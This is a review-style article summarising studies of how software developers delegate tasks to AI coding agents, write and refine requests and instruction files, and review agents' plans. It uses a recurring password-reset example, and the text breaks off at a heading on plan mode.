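# Studies of how developers and knowledge workers negotiate plans with AI agents

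## What it means to negotiate a plan with an AI agent, and how it is studied

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes several actions with tools to reach a goal set by a person. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs the tests. A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes up the result. Because the agent chooses many of the steps itself, the person has to find out what those steps are and make them fit what they wanted, before, during or after the work. Most studies of this process concern software developers, and agents also do much of their work in software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface.

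### The loop, the plan and the substep

Some definitions of an AI agent are narrower than others. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages, and cites the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study from Microsoft, also required that the system plan autonomously, and excluded tools that only complete code as the programmer types. The narrower definition is more useful for studying how people negotiate plans, because code-completion tools have no plan to negotiate.

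After a person states a goal, the language model writes a next step and names a tool to carry it out, such as one that opens a file, runs a command or fetches a web page. Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result, which may be the text of a file or an error message, to the model's input. The model then uses that result to write another step. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or a question, or the person stops the run. The steps can differ from those proposed at the start because results can change what the agent does next. For example, a failed test can send a coding agent back to a file it has already changed, and a search result can lead a research agent into a subtopic that nobody mentioned.

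Here, a plan means the steps an agent proposes or follows, whether it writes them out or they become visible only in what it does. Some coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent reads and proposes but is not supposed to edit the code until the person approves. A substep is one of the smaller choices the agent makes in carrying out a step, and the written plan often leaves it out. A divergence is a difference between a step the agent takes or proposes and what the person intended or would have accepted.

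Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop asks a coding agent to add password reset by email. The shop already sends order confirmations through a mail service, and the developer expects the reset emails to use it too, but doesn't say so. The agent proposes four steps: create a reset token, send the reset email, add a page for the new password, and write tests. The developer agrees. For the second step, the agent installs a new mail library and sends the email through that instead.

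The written plan contained no errors, but its step "Send reset email" fits the existing service and the new library equally well. The divergence is in a substep that the plan never stated.

Other differences do no harm. The developer might have written the tests first, while the agent writes them last, but either order produces the same tested feature. The developer might have expected a plain two-line email and get one with the shop's logo. These plans differ but still mesh, meaning that both can be carried out together. The new library does not mesh with the developer's plan, which sends all mail through one service, where the team keeps its credentials and checks for failed deliveries. The agent's plan sends some of the mail around that service. Tests may well still pass, since the email arrives.

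Matters on which the developer had no plan fall in between. If the agent makes the reset link expire after an hour, the developer may never have thought about expiry, and may decide only on seeing the number that fifteen minutes would be better. The definition of divergence therefore includes what the person *would have* accepted, which also makes divergence hard to measure. An observer can see that a developer approved a change, but not whether the developer would have approved it after noticing the library. Overtrust (relying on an agent more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies) produces approvals that the developer might not have given after noticing such a detail.

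"Negotiate" is a fair word for fitting such plans together, because each side holds only part of what the plan needs. The developer knows about the mail service and why the team wants only one, while the agent's output contains the steps that will change the code. The idea that the parts must mesh comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, describes plans as typically partial, with details left to settle later, and treats a shared intention as a framework within which people bargain over those details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates a failure to mesh with two people who both intend to paint the house, one of them green all over and the other purple. Dhanorkar and colleagues also use the word "negotiating" for developers who ask an agent why it thinks a design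 needs two classes. The parallel with Bratman's account is limited because the developer can overrule the agent or switch it off, whereas Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, confines his cases to people with no such asymmetry of authority between them. Using the word "negotiate" also leaves open whether an agent has intentions. Interface researchers have long studied the practical side under the name of mixed-initiative interaction. An early source is Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), on how to combine automated services with direct control by the user.

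### From completing a line to working for an hour

The tools have changed much faster than researchers publish. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the early changes in *Programming by Chat*. When GitHub Copilot was released in 2021, it could only suggest short stretches of code at the cursor, which the programmer accepted or ignored. Around 2023, tools added chat, so developers could describe a problem and get code back in a conversation. Then Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and later versions of Copilot gave the assistant access to the whole project, so that it could edit several files and run commands. By February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined "vibe coding" for accepting generated code without reading the diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes.

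With command-line agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the developer hands over a task, and the agent plans and carries out many steps before reporting back. Anthropic notes that many of the most sophisticated agents in 2025 still worked in a single conversational thread, but that by February 2026 there were systems of several agents that ran for hours.

Runs that long are unusual, though. The median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An average over all sessions therefore mostly reflects short exchanges rather than the long runs in which an agent makes the most choices alone.

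Early results can fail to carry over, most obviously because the person is now judging something different. A programmer who got a bad completion in 2021 had a few lines to read, while the developer in the password reset example has to judge a plan, edits across several files and perhaps a new library. Tang and colleagues found that existing schemes for classifying programmers' behaviour, which were made for code completion, transferred poorly to long conversations, so they wrote a new one from scratch.

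Even findings about true agents can become outdated quickly. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. If so, we can infer little from this finding about developers whose agents run for an hour. The users also change, because the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so the same measurement taken two months apart covers a different group of users.

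Findings that depend on how long agents run or how often they make mistakes will probably become outdated first. Findings about what people leave out of their requests should last longer, because a better model does not make the developer mention the mail service, though it may find the service in the code.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have used six main kinds of evidence. The new mail library makes the differences between them fairly concrete.

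| Evidence | What it could show about the library | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Whether more developers catch the library when the plan names it | Whether they would catch it in a project of their own |
| Field observation | The moment when a developer at work stops at an unfamiliar name in the code | How common this is, and whether the observer's presence made the developer more careful |
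| Interview | Why a developer objects to a second library, or let one through | Whether the developer checks as often as they say |
| Survey | How many developers say that they look for new libraries | What they do when the code is in front of them |
| Session log | The message "use the existing mail service", and how late it came | A library that the developer never noticed, or rejected with a click |
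| Repository data | That the library entered the project, and perhaps that a later change took it out | Whether anyone had wanted the existing service |

Unlike the other methods, experiments assign people at random to two versions of a tool, so researchers can show that the version caused the difference in what people did. But experiments are less realistic. Tang and colleagues point out that controlled studies give developers tasks chosen by the researchers in unfamiliar codebases, whereas in ordinary work developers pursue their own goals and build up context over time. This is a serious limitation for studying divergence, because that context makes up much of the developer's half of the plan. Someone who first saw the online shop twenty minutes ago has no settled expectation about its mail service for the agent to violate, unless the researchers supply one.

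Observing people at their own work recovers the missing context, but usually for only a few people. Recordings that programmers publish themselves are easier to obtain, but people may work differently when narrating to an audience than when alone. The largest study of prompts from such videos known to Tang and colleagues covered 254 prompts.

Interviews and surveys rely on self-report. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I approve every single line." Another had "reviewed every line" of a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, and thought the lines "looked legit". These statements may both be true, but they describe very different checks. Even honest people also cannot report a divergence they never noticed. A survey can reach many more people than an interviewer can, but it has the same limitation and doesn't allow the follow-up questions that make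 a remark like the second developer's informative.

The make-up of the group also matters. All 17 developers used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, which sells GitHub Copilot. The researchers hadn't planned to rely so heavily on Microsoft developers, but non-disclosure agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. They also asked each person what they did before, during and after a run, and they acknowledge that this shaped the stages of oversight they describe. The interviews are good evidence that certain practices and reasons exist, but we can't tell from them how common those are.

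Session logs don't depend on developers' recall. Tang and colleagues collected 74,998 messages that 899 developers had written to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 chat sessions between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers had used an export tool to save the chats in public repositories, which are online stores of a project's files and history. No researcher had requested or observed the chats. The sample favors small projects, since 67.3 percent of the repositories had a single contributor and the median one had 15 recorded changes over four active days. A team with a shared mail service and a colleague who objects to adding a second library is not typical of this sample. The researchers also excluded 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, partly because the logs mixed users' messages with tool output, so the study provides little evidence about the most independent agents.

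The logs also do not consistently record clicks, including those that accept or reject code or cancel a response. A developer who sees the new library and rejects it without typing anything may look much the same in the log as one who never saw it.

The team had a language model, GPT-5 mini, sort the 75,000 messages into 20 categories of intention because there were too many to read carefully. One category, which is close to divergence, covers messages that redirect the assistant when its output runs but misses what the user wanted. To test the labels, two researchers sorted 400 messages by hand. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.669 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the boundaries between categories are unclear even to people. The two then settled on a final set of labels to compare with the model's. Averaged over the categories, 77 percent of the model's labels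 were right, and it found 85 percent of the labels it should have found. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.802. That is good enough for broad patterns but less reliable for the exact share of any one category, especially since the model saw only the previous exchange, cut to 1,000 characters a message, while the researchers could read the whole session. The model could easily mislabel a complaint that refers to an instruction from ten messages earlier.

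Repository data come from the end of the process. A typical measure is the share of an agent's pull requests (proposed changes that a reviewer checks before they enter a project) that the project accepts. These data can cover a huge number of projects and show what became of the code, but they usually contain no trace of any disagreement over the plan, such as an argument about which mail library to use.

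Companies hold the fullest logs, which cover their own products. Anthropic could follow entire Claude Code sessions and used about 500,000 of them in one comparison, which no outside researcher could match. But Claude labelled the sessions, and for privacy reasons the company's researchers could not read them to check the labels. Where they could test Claude's judgement, it sometimes identified human involvement in an action when there was none. The reported doubling of Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks between August and December 2025 also relies on Claude's classification of which tasks were hard and which succeeded. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people now give them. That may be right, but the conclusion suits a company that sells the agent, and outsiders cannot check its figures in the way they can check the work of Tang and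 colleagues, who published the program for collecting the same chats.

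## Deciding what to delegate and how much freedom to give

The first decision is whether to delegate a task to an agent at all. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking developers, because session logs don't record the tasks developers do alone. The second decision is how closely to supervise the agent. It matters because a request such as "add password reset by email" leaves most of the method open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users who delegate a task to an agent also delegate considerable authority over how to do it. In the online shop, the developer who hands over the reset feature also hands over the choice of mail library, probably without thinking of it.

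### When developers keep the work

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. The developers could give more than one reason for working without an agent. Fifty-nine percent did so when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38 percent when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. To judge this, developers have to estimate how much they will need to explain before they start. Fifty-one percent worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Better agents should need less guidance, but developers would still have this reason to do some tasks themselves, because they don't get the practice if they delegate.

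The researchers recruited people first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Participants could earn six dollars for a valid response. The researchers received 583 submissions and discarded almost two-thirds of them. They used fixed rules to remove 122, including incomplete answers, duplicates, failed attention checks and five in which the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. The largest group they removed was 251 responses from people in the social media channel who finished in under 13 minutes, though the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

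The time limit probably removed some honest developers who answered quickly, and it may have missed some dishonest respondents who took their time. But the main results had the same direction in both recruitment channels, and the limit excluded nobody from Prolific. A larger limitation is that only current users could take part, so the reasons for working alone come from people who otherwise use agents, half of them daily. All the answers are self-reports about the past month or a recent typical month, and the researchers had no logs to check them against.

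### Developers differ more than activities do

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy the developers gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). In testing, 53 percent gave agents high autonomy (4 or 5), as did 51 percent in documentation, compared with 39 percent in security and compliance and 34 percent in planning. Answers varied widely within each activity. For example, 12 percent kept the agent under close supervision in testing, and 13 percent let it work independently in planning.

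The researchers then estimated how much of this variation came from differences between developers and how much from differences between activities. In their statistical model, differences in how much freedom developers gave agents overall accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation (95 percent confidence interval 22.7 to 32.7). Differences in the average ratings for activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2.1 percent (0.4 to 4.8). Neither accounted for the other 70.3 percent. A second model, which didn't assume equal distances between the five points on the scale, gave nearly the same split.

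The figures are consistent with developers paying close attention to what kind of work they are delegating. Suppose one developer rates testing 5 and planning 2, while another rates testing 2 and planning 5. The two activities have the same average rating, and so do the two developers, so the model would put all of this variation in the unexplained 70 percent. That share also includes measurement error, and the survey can't separate personal patterns from this error because each developer rated each activity only once.

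The activities are also broad. "Testing" could mean checking that a logo appears or checking that the shop charges the right amount, and a developer might supervise these very differently. Some of the 27.6 percent may reflect differences between developers' projects rather than their temperaments, since about half of the respondents worked with confidential code and about a third on safety-critical systems. The tools may also contribute, because many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project. Whatever the cause, the name of the activity is a poor guide to how much freedom a particular developer will report giving an agent.

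*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey, seems to give the task more weight. It asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models placed the 1,535 answers about particular tasks on a five-level scale, and two researchers checked a sample. Seventy-four percent of the answers fell at or below the middle level, where AI produces the work but the developer must approve it before it takes effect.

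The type of task clearly mattered. Compared with development work such as coding and bug fixing, the odds of accepting a higher level were 0.42 times as large for design and planning, 0.33 times as large for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication, and 1.67 times as large for testing, code review and security. The contrast with the later survey may come partly from the questions, since the Microsoft developers described what they would accept in the future, whereas Wu and colleagues asked what people grant now. Including mentoring probably also widened the differences between tasks, because developers often wanted no AI in it.

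But the Microsoft results also suggest that accepted autonomy depends on the individual developer. All the measured predictors together, including the type of task, explained 7 percent of the variation in accepted autonomy, and adding a term for the individual developer raised this to 49 percent. So the two surveys disagree less than they appear to. However, a developer's answers about several tasks could come from the same few sentences, which would make the answers look more alike than they are.

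Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers with more experience of AI tools and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years of building software made no clear difference. Developers accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with. One wanted to keep writing code because "I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems in programming". Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work, even if they welcomed its suggestions. These are associations from a single survey at one company, so they don't establish causation.

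### Dividing the work or doing it together

A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show how a developer supervises an agent. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers adapted a framework made for autopilots and industrial robots into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable assets so the developer doesn't have to repeat the same guidance. Two developers could reasonably give the same rating of 3 even if one writes a detailed plan and steps away while the other starts with a sentence and watches every step.

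In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve the agents' actions without close review more often, so developers who supervise less in one way don't necessarily make up for it in another. Outside software, participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also judged the parts of the decision separately: how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should make the consequential decisions.

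*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) goes further and calls the notion of AI autonomy a dead end. It describes agents as tools that follow prompts, and argues that the real engineering problem is whether the agent interprets the prompt as the developer meant it and whether the developer understands the resulting code. Wu and colleagues' finding that developers intervened most often over misunderstood tasks gives this view some support. "Autonomy" is still a useful word for permissions, since developers decide whether an agent may run a command without asking.

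Ververs and colleagues instead asked who should do each of 19 parts of the work. They advertised the survey through their own networks and LinkedIn groups in August and September 2026 and kept 242 of 413 responses. Most respondents worked in Germany, and 171 used coding agents at least monthly. The researchers don't claim the sample represents developers in general.

Of the 171 users, 86 percent wanted the human to decide, wholly or mainly, whether a change is ready to ship, and 83 percent wanted the same for deciding what a task must achieve. For throwaway prototypes, 84 percent wanted the agent to do all or most of the work. Opinions divided over who should split the work into chunks that a person can review: 27 percent leaned towards the human, 43 percent towards the agent, and 30 percent wanted both about equally. Four prominent early adopters whose 2025 writings the researchers analysed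 had kept this job for themselves. Splitting up the work is a large part of planning, so many of the 2026 users apparently wanted the agent to help make the plan as well as follow it. But four bloggers and 171 survey respondents are very different groups, so time may not explain all of the change.

The survey also described two styles of working. In the first, developer and agent divide the labor, so the developer is free while the agent works but must judge the result afterwards. In the second, they collaborate throughout, which takes continuous attention but leads to few misunderstandings and gives the developer a good understanding of the result. For an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, 78 percent of users leaned towards collaboration, compared with 34 percent for a familiar task whose result is easy to check.

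The password reset helps explain why someone might collaborate on a simple task. It looks easy to check, because the developer can see whether the email arrives. A developer who divided the work could run that check and miss the new library, while one who followed along might see the agent install it. But the survey didn't test whether collaboration catches more of these divergences, and it had already described the style as having few misunderstandings.

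Respondents also meant different things by "collaboration." In 154 written answers, Ververs and colleagues found that most respondents thought of particular steps done together, such as agreeing on the problem before the agent implements a solution alone. Others meant the whole development process, including stretches when the agent works by itself. One of them counted writing the agent's guidelines as collaboration, though the researchers had classed such guidelines as a way to divide the work. Fourteen answers included personal preferences with no engineering reason. In one of these, a developer with almost 30 years' experience wrote, "I never want to write a single line again." The 34 percent may therefore include people who would work with an agent in different ways.

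### What core and peripheral developers hand over

Repository data can show what developers did with an agent's work, at least when the work ended in a pull request. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests from Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, with data up to August 2025. They scored each developer by the share of a project's closed pull requests they had written or reviewed. They classed roughly the top fifth (390 developers) as core and the other 1,311 as peripheral.

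| Accepted agent pull requests | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,060 | 5,759 |
| Median review comments, where there were any | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Changed by a developer before acceptance | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged after all automated checks passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged with no automated checks run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers used agents most for tests and documentation, which made up 42.7 percent of their accepted agent pull requests. Peripheral developers spread theirs almost evenly over tests, documentation, new features and bug fixes, at 19 to 20 percent each. The gap is small, since tests and documentation together still made up nearly 40 percent of their total. The study doesn't compare these with pull requests that the same people wrote without agents, so we can't tell whether core developers choose tests for the agent or do more testing in general.

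In review, core developers more often suggested a different solution, while peripheral developers more often commented on how the code was organized. Overall, though, the kinds of comments the two groups made did not differ significantly in statistical terms. In both groups, most agent code was merged unchanged. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper reports 4,339 pull requests with developer modifications in its methods section but 1,653 in its results.

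The difference in automated checks is larger. Many projects run tests and formatting rules on every proposed change, and Cynthia and colleagues compared the results of these checks in cases where the same developer assigned the task and merged the change. Peripheral developers were nearly twice as likely to merge when no check had run. They also merged more often after a failure (20.0 percent of cases against 16.5 percent). One repeatedly told Copilot that its tests were failing, then accepted the change with two checks still failing. Merges without checks presumably include those in projects that never set any up, so they don't always indicate haste.

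"Peripheral" developers aren't necessarily inexperienced either. Because the score is a share of one project's pull requests, a full-time engineer on a huge project can score lower than the owner of a small one. Some of the gap in checks may come from differences between projects rather than from how carefully developers supervise their agents.

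## How developers specify a coding task

A complete request for a coding task would include a goal, the constraints on how to reach it, the context the agent needs, and a test of success. In the online shop, the request "Add password reset by email" contains only the goal. A complete version would add the constraint that all mail goes through the existing service, context such as where to find that service in the code, and a test, which might be that a customer receives the email and can log in with a new password.

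The effect of an omission depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, compared complete task descriptions with versions whose goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. An unclear goal lowered the share of runs that completed the task by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. With unclear context, agents did no better and used on average about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. The new mail library is a problem of this last kind. The agent finishes the feature, so the developer sees no failure that would prompt a closer look.

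Leaving details out of a request can do more immediate damage in operations work, such as managing servers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on incomplete operations requests and found that agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the request left the target unclear.

Developers often leave details out of their prompts. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined prompts that had produced unsatisfactory edits in the tool Transform Code. Missing specifics, such as a value the code should use, came up 28 times, as did missing instructions about operations, functions or edge cases. Missing background on the codebase came up 11 times. A poor prompt isn't always the cause of a bad edit, since the researchers saw nothing to improve in five of the prompts.

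Developers can't always fill these gaps by being more careful. *RealSWE* (2026), another set of test tasks, recommends that people state the behavior they want when they request a bug fix, and explain why they want a feature when they request one. But it notes that users may not realize this information matters, or may not have worked it out themselves. Teams also know things that nobody has written down. "Some context simply is not in the code," one practitioner says in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). The shop's reason for sending all its mail through one service could easily be unwritten too.

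### Refining the request after seeing the output

Developers asked the assistant to build something new in only 5.9 percent of the messages that Tang and colleagues collected from Cursor and GitHub Copilot chats. They asked it to adjust existing or unfinished code in 24.8 percent, and redirected it after it had missed their intention in 7.2 percent. The researchers call this pattern progressive specification, in which developers begin with a partial request, look at the output, and then add or change requirements.

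| What the message does | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Asks for new or changed code | 34.5% |
| Reports a failure | 24.0% |
| Asks for information or advice | 19.2% |
| Delegates other work, such as running commands or writing documents | 16.5% |
| Supplies context or rules for the assistant | 14.1% |
| Steers the session, for instance with "continue" | 11.5% |
| Asks the assistant to check code or its output | 4.0% |

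The shares add up to more than 100 percent because about 30 percent of the messages had more than one label.

A session about the password reset could pass through several of these categories. The developer first asks for something new ("Add password reset by email"). They try the result and describe a symptom ("The email never arrives"). After an attempted fix, they report that the error persists ("Still nothing"). The next fix works, but the developer notices an unfamiliar library among the changes and redirects the agent ("Use our existing mail service"). They then read the email and request a modification ("Make the link expire after 15 minutes"). Finally, they confirm the result ("Works").

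This sequence is invented, but parts of it follow patterns in the logs. A message reporting a failed fix was 2.87 times as likely right after a symptom description as it was overall. Some real messages were very short because they relied on what came before, such as the correction "Nope, still gray."

The developer in this session had wanted to use the existing mail service from the start but thought about expiry only on seeing the email. Message counts can't distinguish requirements a developer left unstated from those they thought of later. The counts also include corrections unrelated to an incomplete request. One developer asked why the assistant wasn't following a preferences file, which suggests the instruction was already there. Another had just added a field to one part of a program and wanted the rest updated to match.

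The counts also give more weight to long sessions. More than half of the sessions had three messages or fewer, but the sessions with four or more contained at least 73 percent of all messages. New requests were more common in the short sessions, at 12.8 percent. Many developers therefore asked for one thing and left. The low overall share of new requests partly reflects the minority who stayed to refine the result. A developer who wrote a thorough first request and then asked for five improvements would add one new request and five modifications to the counts.

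*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it traced each requirement to the messages that supported it. Developers rarely gave a complete specification at the start, even within a single session. Among 34 tasks that spanned several sessions, those with more requirements raised only in later sessions also tended to have more of their final code first written in those sessions (a rank correlation of 0.69). This suggests that the later messages added substantial work, although some correlation is expected because developers seldom write code for a requirement they haven't thought of.

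However, some experienced developers surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reported writing long initial prompts with file names, error messages and style guides. Such developers may be less common in Tang and colleagues' sample, which consists mostly of small personal projects. Even in that sample, opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, about twice the average of 499 for later messages.

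### Handing over the whole issue or working in parts

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work on 33 open issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects. Nearly all the developers had recently contributed to these projects, so they had background knowledge that people in laboratory studies often lack. Only three had used Cursor before. The sessions took place in early 2025 and lasted about an hour. The researchers asked all the participants to try the agent for everything and make only small changes by hand.

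Some participants gave the agent the whole issue description and asked it to solve the issue. Others split the issue into smaller tasks and requested them one at a time, moving to the next once they were satisfied with the result.

| | Whole issue at once | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 38% | 83% |
| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Requests for code that included the developer's own knowledge of the project | 47% | 64% |

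Participants resolved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four they abandoned for reasons unrelated to the agent. An issue counted as resolved if the participant was satisfied with the code, though in six cases they still wanted to do some configuration or testing after the session. By this measure, the password reset would count as resolved if the developer was happy with it, even if they never noticed the new library.

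Half of the 269 prompts asked for code changes. Twenty-seven percent asked for explanations of existing code, 16 percent asked the agent to run tests, and 11 percent asked about changes the agent had made. A prompt could ask for several of these. The agent also changed code after 38 percent of the prompts that hadn't requested changes.

Participants often held back what they knew until they had seen a first attempt. They supplied knowledge of the project, such as a convention about version numbers, in 49 percent of requests for new code but 65 percent of requests to refine it. These participants knew their projects, so ignorance of the codebase can't be the only reason for progressive specification. They resolved 14 of the 22 issues in which they supplied such knowledge and 2 of the 7 in which they didn't.

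Participants also followed the agent's work live for 84 percent of prompts, and for 95 percent of responses that included code changes. After responses with code changes, they read the diff 67 percent of the time and the agent's explanation 31 percent of the time. For 23 percent of prompts, they found watching sufficient and read neither. They stopped the agent early in 11 percent of cases.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a few months later said they rarely watched their agents. The setting probably explains much of the difference. Most of Kumar's participants were new to the tool, and they thought aloud while a researcher observed them. Most also controlled the researcher's computer remotely, so they couldn't easily do other work while the agent ran.

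Participants chose their own strategies and may have used the incremental one on easier issues, so its higher success rate doesn't establish that developers should divide up their issues. One participant's account suggests the opposite pattern, since they trusted the agent with a self-contained issue but gave it more direction when an issue involved several parts of the codebase. If others did the same, they used the incremental strategy on harder issues, and the comparison understates its advantage.

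However, an issue can be large and still have an obvious solution. Developers need some idea of the solution to divide an issue into steps, and those who have one are more likely to succeed with any strategy. The kind of issue also mattered, as participants fixed all five bugs that concerned only the user interface but only five of the 13 others. Bugs with unknown causes are hard to fix and hard to divide up in advance, so they could lower the success rate of the whole-issue strategy even if the strategy didn't cause the failures.

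The study covered only 29 issues, so a few different outcomes would also change the percentages a lot. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and warn against generalizing broadly. Their results make working in parts a sensible default for a developer who can identify the parts, but they don't establish that working this way caused the success.

### Instructions that apply to every task

Developers can write lasting instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the coding tool loads at the start of a session, so they don't have to repeat every constraint in each request. The shop's file could include the line "Send all email through the existing mail service." Developers also set limits in the chat. In the logs of Tang and colleagues, 6.1 percent of messages specified how the assistant should behave, for instance by telling it to analyze the code without changing it.

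*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found at least one of these two files in 26.3 percent. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. Almost all contained rules, and about half had a rule on verifying work before declaring it done. But 74 percent of the individual directives gave no reason. It isn't known whether adding reasons would change what agents do.

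These files also have gaps. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 of them and found instructions about security in 14.8 percent, performance in 14.5 percent and the user interface in 8.7 percent. Such counts by topic are approximate. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements himself, his choice of subject area matched the language models' labels only 43 to 50 percent of the time.

Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instructions from 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits (recorded sets of code changes) that agents had made under them. A language model wrote a small program to check each instruction, and the researchers could check 2,053 instructions. The average compliance rate was 59.8 percent. For 54.4 percent of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and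 for 37.3 percent they complied in none.

The split is partly a product of the method. The researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71 percent correctly implemented the instruction. A common error was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Since the same program judged every commit for a given instruction, one such error could make agents appear never to follow a rule they always followed. Other programs reported compliance by default when there was nothing to check, which raises the measured compliance rates. Many instructions also had only one relevant commit, so their rate had to be 0 or 100 percent. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86 percent were still at one extreme or the other.

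Voria and colleagues also did not compare these agents with ones that lacked the file, so an agent may have used the right naming style only because the surrounding code did. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) made such a comparison and found that supplying a project's policies modestly reduced the average number of violations, from 7.7 to 6.6. Even in the best configuration, the top model violated about 30 percent of the policies.

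Two other experiments found that context files did not clearly improve whether agents solved their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents generally followed the files' instructions, which led to more testing and higher costs but no significant gain in success. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times and found no measurable effect on correctness. The agents failed because they implemented features badly, not because they lacked knowledge that a file could have supplied.

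However, these experiments measured whether the code worked, and a password reset can work even if it uses the wrong mail library. An instruction file can still be worth writing if it makes the agent more likely to use the existing service. The compliance studies suggest that the developer should also check that the agent used it.

### Which omissions are worth avoiding

The incomplete requests in these studies could mean that developers specify tasks badly, or that they sensibly use a first attempt to find out what they want. The password reset request is an example of both.

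Leaving out the mail service was a mistake, because the developer needed only one sentence to tell the agent to use it. If they discover the new library a week later, they have to remove it, connect the feature to the existing service and test everything again. If they don't discover it, some failed deliveries go unnoticed.

Leaving out the expiry time was reasonable. To avoid every omission of this kind, the developer would also have to specify the wording of the email, the logo, and what happens when a customer requests two resets in a row. The agent might handle most of these acceptably, and the developer may have no preference about some of them until they see the result. Kumar and colleagues note that developers can't easily foresee which information will matter, and that putting all of it in one prompt can be tedious. Changing the expiry time later may only require editing one number.

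Progressive specification therefore works best for choices that the developer will see in the result and can easily change. It works poorly for constraints that a finished feature can violate without visible signs, as the results of *AM-Bench* also suggest. Those constraints belong in the request or the instruction file, but the developer has to remember them.

Agents only sometimes make up for what the developer forgets. For *BASIS* (2026), experienced software engineers read real coding sessions and looked for gaps between what the user had asked for and what the task required. When there was a gap, the agent followed the request literally about 47 percent of the time. It asked a question but kept the user's mistaken framing in another 34 percent of cases, and it recognized the gap and acted on it in only 19 percent. If the shop's developer had forgotten about the existing service and asked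 for a suitable mail library, an agent that asked which library they preferred would have left the mistake in place.

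## Drafting and reviewing a coding plan before any code is written

A written plan gives the developer another chance to notice what the request left out. If the developer reads "install a mail library" in the plan and disagrees, they can object in one sentence, with no code to undo. This only works if the plan mentions the library and the developer reads that line.

### Plan mode step by step

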